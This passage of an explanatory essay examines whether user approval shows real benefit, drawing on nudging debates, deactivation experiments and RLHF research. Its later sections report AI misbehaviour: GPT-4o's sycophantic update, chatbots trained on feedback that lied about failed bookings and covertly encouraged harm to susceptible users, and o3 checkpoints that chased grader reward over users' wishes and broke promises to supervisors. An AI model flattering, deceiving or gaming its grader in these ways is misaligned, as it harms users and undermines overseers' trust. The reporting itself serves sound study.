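In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein argued that governments and employers should steer people's choices, without taking options away, to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden asked what "as judged by themselves" means when people's judgments vary, and argued that the book switches between two readings. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), an online outline of the debate, reports his objections to both. The first reading covers only people who want help with their self-control, who are fairly rare. The second appeals to the preferences people would supposedly have if they made no errors, which leaves them at the mercy of whoever does the nudging.

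Sunstein's reply, *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017), separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. In the second, a nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, they would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. If the office worker had been meaning to learn the assistant but kept putting it off, her employer would be helping her with self-control by installing it. If she came to want it only because her employer had installed it, her case is of the third kind.

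*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of the third group from the exchange. In it, Mary starts out in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, she starts out in an expensive plan with better coverage and prefers that one. Either default leaves her better off by her own judgment, so an employer can't use that judgment to choose between them. Sunstein's solution is to ask which plan is better for her welfare, and to accept that her preferences may not be the best measure of it.

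Sugden thinks this gives up the promise that people themselves will be the judges. He objects that people's preferences depend on the context, so no one can use them to decide which context to create. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he denies that the dispute is about whether to trust judgments from before or after a nudge.

This is a strong objection to citing the office worker's approval if she would have been just as content without the assistant. An employer can investigate whether she would have been. If staff with and without a license are both happy with what they have, they resemble Mary, and approval after use is no reason to prefer one arrangement. If most people without a license want one after watching a colleague use it for a week, their judgments depend much less on whether they already have one.

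### No hidden self to consult

Some economists try to break this sort of tie by asking what a person would choose if she had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued that this treats people as if each had a perfectly rational self trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with a flawless memory and unlimited reasoning power, he might still prefer whichever he sees first, and it isn't clear what error he would be making. Better reasoning can help him get what he wants without necessarily giving him a stable preference between cake and fruit.

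The same may be true of the office worker and the $15 license. Her employer has corrected her beliefs about errors and time saved, but her judgments still differ by $6. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no further fact about what she really prefers. Bernheim can accept this and report the range. An employer who insists on a single figure would have to choose one for her and treat it as her preference.

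In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might want, even if they want different things at different times. On this view, the worker is better off if she can have the assistant for $15 a month and cancel whenever she likes. If she declines it in September and pays for it in October, she has used the same opportunity both times, and nobody needs to decide which choice was right.

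Sugden's view suits customers who pay for their own chatbots better than it suits staff whose employer picks their software. It also has some awkward results. More options don't always help, as Bernheim illustrates with a dieter who enjoys his salad less when pizza is on the menu. And the freedom to use an assistant can reduce a worker's later freedom, if after a year she can no longer write without it. An employer who took Sugden's view would worry about that loss even if the worker didn't mind it, because she might want to write for herself again one day. The employer wouldn't need her October rating to decide whether to offer the assistant, only an assurance that she could refuse it and still do her job.

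## Experiments that can separate benefit from habit

An employer can learn what the assistant does for the office worker without choosing between her September and October judgments, for example by taking it away from randomly chosen staff and comparing them with the staff who keep it. Researchers have run experiments like this several times with social media and, in 2026, with ChatGPT. Some of these experiments also measured how much people thought the product was worth, so we can check whether it did them as much good as they believed.

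To measure someone's willingness to accept for a product, economists ask for the lowest payment she would take to give it up, then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her answer, she receives that price and has to give up the product. If it is lower, she keeps the product and gets no money. Suppose her true minimum is $80. Her best answer is $80, because a higher or lower one could leave her worse off. If she says $120, hoping for more, and the draw is $100, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says $50 and the draw is $60, she has to give up the product for less than it is worth to her.

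### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and the average was about $180. The researchers then randomly chose a group from those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

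The people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarized. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. After the four weeks, they kept using Facebook less than the control group did, and they put a lower value on it.

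If users had known exactly how much Facebook benefited them, and habit had played no part, a month away shouldn't have changed the price they asked for giving it up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much people gain from Facebook. But the lower price isn't necessarily the correct one. People may have learned that they didn't need Facebook much, or the habit may have faded. They may also have got used to being without it, in which case status quo bias was now lowering their price instead of raising it.

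A small rise in well-being after leaving Facebook also doesn't prove that people were wrong to want it, since they may care about following the news even if doing so makes them gloomier. The experiment provides little evidence about people who wanted more than $102 to leave, and they may have had the most to lose.

### Habit and self-control

The Facebook experiment doesn't show how much of their use people would have preferred to avoid. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for two separate causes of heavy use, habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that use today increases later use. A self-control problem means that a person uses something more than she had planned to. The same authors' later summary for policymakers, also titled *Digital addiction* (2026), repeats Becker and Murphy's point that a habit alone need not hurt anyone.

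The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of five apps, including Facebook and YouTube, and their phones' web browsers. To test for habit, they spent three weeks paying a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. If habit had played no part, use should have gone straight back up when the payments stopped. Six weeks later, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

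To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. A person who uses an app exactly as much as she wants has no reason to set a limit, but 89% of the group set limits without being paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and on average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

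The researchers combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. By that estimate, a company that counted every minute as a sign of benefit would have been wrong about nearly a third of them. The error would have varied widely between users, because self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

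The estimated harm was small in money terms, at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it. Paying people to cut back raised their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The payments had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

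An AI company could run both tests on a chatbot. If most users turned down limits, it would be harder to argue that they came back against their own wishes. But the 2022 paper also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form, so some who turned down limits might have benefited from them. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, so a company that hid the feature in a settings menu would probably see far fewer people use it.

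### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person can be well informed, have perfect self-control and still use something that makes her worse off, if she uses it only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money the students would want, or would pay, for three different ways of going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. These are the averages among users of each platform:

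| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have offered other participants at the university money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows can both be true because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being if she uses TikTok while a share X of other students do, and u(0, X) her well-being if she doesn't use it while they do. Set her well-being in a world without TikTok, u(0, 0), to zero. As TikTok is free,

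value of having TikTok while others use it = u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

value of TikTok existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −$24

It follows that u(1, X) is −$24 and u(0, X) is −$79. Compared with TikTok disappearing from campus, the average user is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off if she left and her friends stayed. It therefore makes sense for her to keep using it while wishing it were gone. An economist who asked only about leaving alone would record the $55 difference as a benefit.

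In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students who wanted everyone to leave the platforms why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out. People who didn't use the platforms were also willing to pay for a campus-wide shutdown. To check whether students just liked the idea of everyone putting down their phones, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. People still wanted to be paid to give those up, even if everyone else had to as well.

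The size of the trap is uncertain. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay for everyone to leave for four weeks. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, but only 46% were willing to pay. The shutdown would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and roughly half of the people who started the surveys chose not to take part in the deactivation study.

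An office could fall into the same trap with AI. If the office worker's colleagues all use assistants to answer email within minutes, her manager may come to expect it of everyone. She would then want a lot of money to give up her own assistant, but might be glad if the whole office gave theirs up. Her employer could test this by asking her to put a price on each option.

### What people say AI is worth

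The main surveys of what AI is worth to Americans ask people only about giving it up themselves. They aim to estimate consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Collis, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated this surplus at $97 billion for generative AI in 2024 by multiplying 82.3 million US users by $98 a month over 12 months. Yet about 44% of users would have given up the tools for a month in return for $1.

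Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person saw one sum, picked at random. The researchers used the share who refused each sum to estimate the average and median payment that users would want.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for a month without AI | $98 | $124.50 |
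| Median payment wanted | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* This time the growth came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

The average is about eleven times the median because a minority of users want far more money than the rest to give up AI. In March 2026, 12% of people refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, the most the researchers allowed, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or almost half. The meaning of the $172 billion therefore depends heavily on why these people refused. Some may run a business with AI and would lose thousands of dollars without it. Others may have forgotten how to do their work alone, like the office worker in the invented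 example whose price quadrupled while her well-being fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out digital addiction and any gain or loss of expertise. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI. The researchers argue that this bias probably affected both surveys, which makes the growth in the estimate more informative than its level. AI models improved a lot between the surveys, and people have good reason to want more money for giving up better tools. But growing dependence would also raise the price, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

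People who use AI for technical work report valuing it much more highly. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this broadly consistent with respondents' belief that AI had made their work up to twice as valuable, but calls the evidence weak. It didn't know people's salaries, so it had an AI model estimate them from each person's employer and location. Answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary.

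METR's main objection is that what an employee would pay for AI is a poor measure of what it adds to her work, because most of the extra value goes to her employer. A programmer who produces twice as much with AI for the same salary might sensibly offer very little for it. One who fears losing her job without AI might offer a lot, even if it has barely improved her work.

METR suggests asking employers for their price too, and asking workers about other useful tools. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar software, the figure for AI would look less impressive. METR also suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

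### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

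Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI than in the control group. People without AI also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. Going without AI had no clear effect on people's emotional state, broader well-being or working hours.

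Users would find it hard to notice an effect like this. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken can see that he got a good answer, but he is unlikely to think about the call to his mother that it replaced. He could rate every answer correctly and still not know that the chatbot was making him slightly lonelier.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made an effort to socialize because they were in a study about life without AI. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. People who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from giving it up, but people who used it more each day did not, which doesn't fit well with the theory that AI replaces human contact.

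Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations. The group that had gone without AI said they were using it less than the control group did, but the account records that participants shared showed no clear difference. If the group had returned to their old level of use, the lasting benefit might have come from friendships they had renewed.

The study can't show whether people were better off overall without ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked but not how much they got done, so AI's main benefit may be missing from the results. They also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most.

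Taking a system away also measures something different from giving it to new users. In the invented example, the office worker who was out of practice scored 8 with the assistant and 4 without it. An experiment that removed it for half a year would measure a 4-point benefit, although she would have scored 10 if she had never started using it. To find out whether she should have started, her employer would need to give the assistant to a random group of new users and follow everyone long enough to see whether their skills declined. The mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues was of this kind, and its unaided exam revealed a loss the students hadn't noticed.

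### Randomizing the default

Taking the AI away from people is expensive, and many will refuse to take part. Changing the default is cheaper, and a company can still learn something from it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to infer people's preferences from such a change, even if the company sees each person choose only once.

In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. If they have to opt out, 65% do. Assume that a default only ever pulls people toward itself. The 40% who opted in then wanted to share their data, since they acted against the default. The 35% who opted out wanted to keep it private, for the same reason. If the company assigned customers to the two policies at random, these shares apply to all its customers. So 75% choose the same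 way under either policy, and of these

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

prefer to share. The other 25% go along with whatever the default is, and their choices don't reveal what they want. Overall, the share of customers who prefer to share their data could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

Mozilla could use this method on the AI features in Firefox. Suppose 4% of users turn a feature off when it is on by default. If 20% turn it on when it is off by default, then 20 out of every 24 users with a consistent choice want it, or 83%. If only 2% turn it on, then 2 out of every 6 want it, or 33%. In both cases 96% of users keep the feature when it is on by default, even though most users with a consistent choice want it only in the first case.

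Most Firefox users in this example follow the default, and they may want something different from the people who don't. Goldin and Reck found in pension data that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their preference for joining the plan. They suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, such as age or income, to estimate what the default-followers would prefer.

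Goldin and Reck's method also assumes that the default doesn't change what people want. That is reasonable for a choice made in the first week, but less so after one group has had a year to get used to the feature. The method also can't detect a mistake that people make under both defaults. The developers METR studied in early 2025 would probably have switched AI on whatever the default was, because they believed it made them faster, and the method would have classified them as preferring AI.

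### Rating again after the results are in

To catch such mistakes, a developer can compare a user's immediate rating with the one she gives after she learns the outcome, as Dietvorst and colleagues did in their study of repeated use.

A later rating can drop just because the user has forgotten how much trouble the system saved her. The developer can account for this by telling only some users about the results and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. Suppose a chatbot helps 400 people choose a phone contract, and they rate its advice 8 out of 10 on average. Three months later, the developer shows a random half of them how much more they have paid than they would have on the best contract for them. This half now rates the advice 6, and the other half rates it 7.5. Half a point of the drop is therefore due to the passage of time, and the other 1.5 points are due to learning about the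 overpayment, which users couldn't see when they first rated the advice.

Later ratings have their own problems, which also matter to developers who want to train AI on them. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, though luck should average out over many users. People who have acted on advice may defend it to avoid admitting a mistake. And for credence goods, such as advice about a marriage, there may be no results to judge by.

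METR would like to survey the same people again to check their predictions. In 2026, the median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. If respondents report much less then, they were too optimistic. If they report 2.5 times, they may be right, or they may be overestimating AI's benefits as consistently as before, so METR would still need to measure their work.

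An employer or developer can choose among these designs according to which explanation for users' approval seems most likely to compete with real benefit:

| Design | Rival explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Take the system away from a random group and measure how they do | Users like it but are no better off with it | Whether they would have been better off never starting |
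| Give the system to a random group of new users and later test them without it | Users value it because they have lost the skill to do without it | Effects that take longer than the experiment |
| Ask for people's price again after a month without the system | They want it only because they are used to having it | Whether they have now got used to being without it |
| Pay people to use it less, then stop paying | They keep using it out of habit | Whether a habit, if there is one, is good for them |
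| Let people set limits on their own use | They use it more than they want to | Overuse that they don't recognize |
| Ask for people's price if everyone gives it up | They use it only because others do | Whether they can predict what that would be like |
| Randomize the default | They keep it because they did nothing | Mistakes they make under either default |
| Tell a random half of users how things turned out, then ask for new ratings | They approve because they can't see the results | Results that nobody can measure |

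## What happens when AI is trained on user approval

Suppose a developer finds, from experiments like these, that the answers users approve of usually help them, and so trains the next model to give more answers like those. This training favors whatever raises approval, whether or not it helps users. The link between approval and benefit may therefore be weaker in the new model's answers, or gone.

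### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Once the scores fit the choices people made, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated.

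The developer then has the AI system answer many requests and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually also penalizes the system for drifting far from how it answered before. Thumbs-up data carry less information than comparisons, because a user who rates one answer doesn't reveal whether she would have preferred another.

The scores reflect which answers people prefer but not why. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that even training that pushes only weakly for high scores makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with users' false beliefs score higher, on average, than answers that correct them. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. If all agreeing answers score alike, and so do all corrections, training that follows the standard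 formula exactly multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where 1.5 is the ratio of 60% to 40% and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. With β = 1, the model ends up agreeing 27% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time.

Training on approval can also help users. By the same arithmetic, if raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

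### How much of a gain in approval is real

To see what training on approval does for users, it helps to split approval into two parts:

A = U + E

Here U is the benefit that an answer brings the user, and E is appeal that brings no benefit, such as the flattery in the advice about quarrels that Cheng and colleagues tested. Measure both relative to the average answer, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. For an answer with approval a,

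expected benefit = a × var(U) / (var(U) + var(E))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If U and E vary equally, half of any gain in approval is real. If E's standard deviation is twice U's, its variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the gain is real.

Suppose the developer generates 32 answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest approval. If U and E have equal variances, that answer has an approval of about 2.9 and an expected benefit of about 1.5, both measured in units of U's standard deviation. If E's standard deviation doubles, approval rises to about 4.6 and the expected benefit falls to about 0.9. The developer would see a bigger improvement in approval in the second case, although users would gain less.

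Under these assumptions users always benefit on average, even if they get only a fifth of the gain. Early results were also encouraging. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on the preferences of paid raters. Raters preferred the answers of a trained version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This result is slightly circular, because the researchers had trained the models for raters' approval. But the trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, and they made things up about half as often when working from a given text. Some of the improvement came from first training the models on example answers written by people.

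### When the link fails

Users stop benefiting if the answers they like best tend to be the ones that help them least. When U and E are correlated, the formula becomes

expected benefit = a × (var(U) + cov(U, E)) / var(A)

where cov(U, E), the covariance, is negative if helpful answers tend to have less empty appeal. Someone who asks about her business plan may most need to hear that it will lose money, and may most enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. If E's standard deviation is twice U's and their correlation is −0.5, the two terms in the numerator cancel out, so an answer with higher approval is no better for her. If the correlation is −0.75, each extra point of approval costs her a quarter of a point of benefit.

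Approval can also lose its value when U and E are independent, if E has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. An answer with an enormous score then almost certainly has an extreme value of E, and its benefit is probably about average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a system can then reach any score while being no more useful than it was before training, even with the usual penalty for drifting. With light-tailed errors, the benefit keeps growing as the developer relaxes the penalty. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

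A developer can't measure these quantities once and rely on them afterwards, because they describe one model's answers. If the model rarely flatters anyone before training, flattery contributes little to the variation in approval and E looks small, but training may then make flattery common.

### Half a million rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used conversations with Claude to study how far real users approve of answers that may be bad for them. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for three risks. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that her relatives are spying on her. It might distort her values, for example by calling her partner "toxic" when she hasn't worked out what matters to her in a relationship. Or it might distort her actions, for example by writing a breakup message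 that she sends word for word.

The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare, and Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risks appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

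The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, and so did those with the same level of risk for values or actions. The pattern held across topics, so it didn't arise just because people rate personal advice more generously than help with code.

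The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or made value judgments that weren't really theirs, but above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

The ratings are low partly because the classifiers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so they have no reason to express regret. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage some harms that users notice but might encourage others that they don't.

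But users may have good reasons for rating risky conversations more highly. In one of the researchers' invented test conversations, a user has a report due, hasn't eaten and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat something immediately, then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers classed the first answer as supporting disempowerment. Many tired, hungry people would prefer it, and they might well be right. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

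The paper lists other limits. A rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked a different part of it, and nobody knows how she would have rated a more careful answer. Users who give ratings may differ from those who don't. The classifiers make mistakes, and they assess only one conversation at a time, so they miss anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never came back to say so. The results come from a single company's chatbot.

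Developers don't have to train on raw user ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 requests likely to provoke disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected those that the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model evidently didn't favor disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings might have led one to expect, but it didn't reliably favor the safer answers either. The result is rough because the requests were unlike ordinary use and the model that classified the answers sometimes treated similar ones differently for no apparent reason.

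### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that gave users' approval a larger part in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the model's memory and data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

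Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and tested them on a sample of users. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose the version users preferred.

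Choosing a version in this way is a form of selection on approval, like keeping the best of 32 answers. It would have favored a flattering version even if the training had used no thumbs-up ratings.

Other users then caught the mistake over a weekend. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to praise the potential of a café serving soggy cereal. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and recognized it only after many answers, or only when they compared answers online. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. The average user might have kept liking the update, in which case a longer test of the same kind would not have stopped it.

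In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the update, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Whether such a signal helps depends on how much weight it gets. Suppose again that there are 32 answers and E's standard deviation is twice U's, but the developer also has experts' ratings, which equal U plus an independent error that varies as much as U.

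| What the developer selects on | Expected benefit of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.93 |
| Experts' ratings alone | 1.46 |
| Experts' ratings plus a quarter of approval | 1.54 |
| Experts' ratings plus all of approval | 1.38 |

Giving user approval a small weight alongside the experts' judgment improves the developer's choice, because users notice some things that the experts miss. But the developer would choose better by ignoring approval than by weighting it equally with the experts' judgment.

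### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI went back to a version from March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version as one of those updates. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

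In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. After they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

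OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire the model on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to choose it over a newer default.

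The second announcement led to more protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 27% expressed emotional attachment and 13% practical dependence, such as having built a way of working with the model, and some expressed both. Other posts objected to losing the choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the campaign, about 10% of the posts the researchers could classify were about users' rights and the governance of AI. A user could reasonably make that complaint whether or not GPT-4o was good for her.

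Many of these users had tried GPT-5 and still wanted the older model, so their judgment was better informed than most. It is less clear what they were losing. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills but that some users may grieve for it as they would for a friend.

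Their approval still influenced later models. OpenAI reports that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

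### Two users in a hundred

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the public noticed. A model that misled only a few users would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) how training on approval could produce such a model. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

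In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about an error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of traveling. In another task, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence asked for advice and rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

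The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the advice task susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The rest rewarded sound advice. The trained chatbot encouraged the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could use background information to tell the two groups apart, so treating them differently earned the most approval. Someone who checked average approval, or read a few dozen conversations at random, would probably have found nothing wrong.

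Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem as well. Adding safety data to the training mix did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, though, the model trained on the filtered data used subtler ways to put users off their trip instead of lying.

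Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward harm, so their experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, not how common it is. The chatbots were also far weaker than today's. But Sharma and colleagues have since found that real users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated those conversations favorably, so at least some real feedback may also reward harm.

### Training on more than approval

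No major developer has to rely on approval alone. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central to training, but developers now often add data generated from written principles for how a model should behave. OpenAI says it combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its guidelines and liked by users. For programming tasks, developers can run the code to see whether it works. When training uses these other signals, a pleasing but wrong answer loses points for being wrong, so calculations based on approval alone overstate the danger.

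Other signals have a weakness too, because a model may learn to pursue a high score for its own sake, at the expense of what the people it works for want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run that included no safety training. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to help users behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, whenever the grader rewards helpful answers.

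The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader favored one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users favored the other. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If a model follows its grader, the two copies should use different styles, each matching the grader's preference in its documents. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over users' as training went on. When the documents instead gave users and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences, training made comparatively little difference.

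Højmark and colleagues also ran a higher-stakes test than the one on quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
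|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite.

These results come mainly from coding tasks, and the trend was much clearer in some than in others. The versions tested also had no safety training, so they don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The researchers didn't test a grader built from user approval, and they note that the same model might try to satisfy its grader in one setting and not in another. If a chatbot did try to satisfy such a grader, E would be appeal it deliberately gave its answers, rather than appeal that some answers happened to have. A developer who expected half of each gain in approval to be real would then probably be too optimistic.

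## Signals that aim at informed or considered approval

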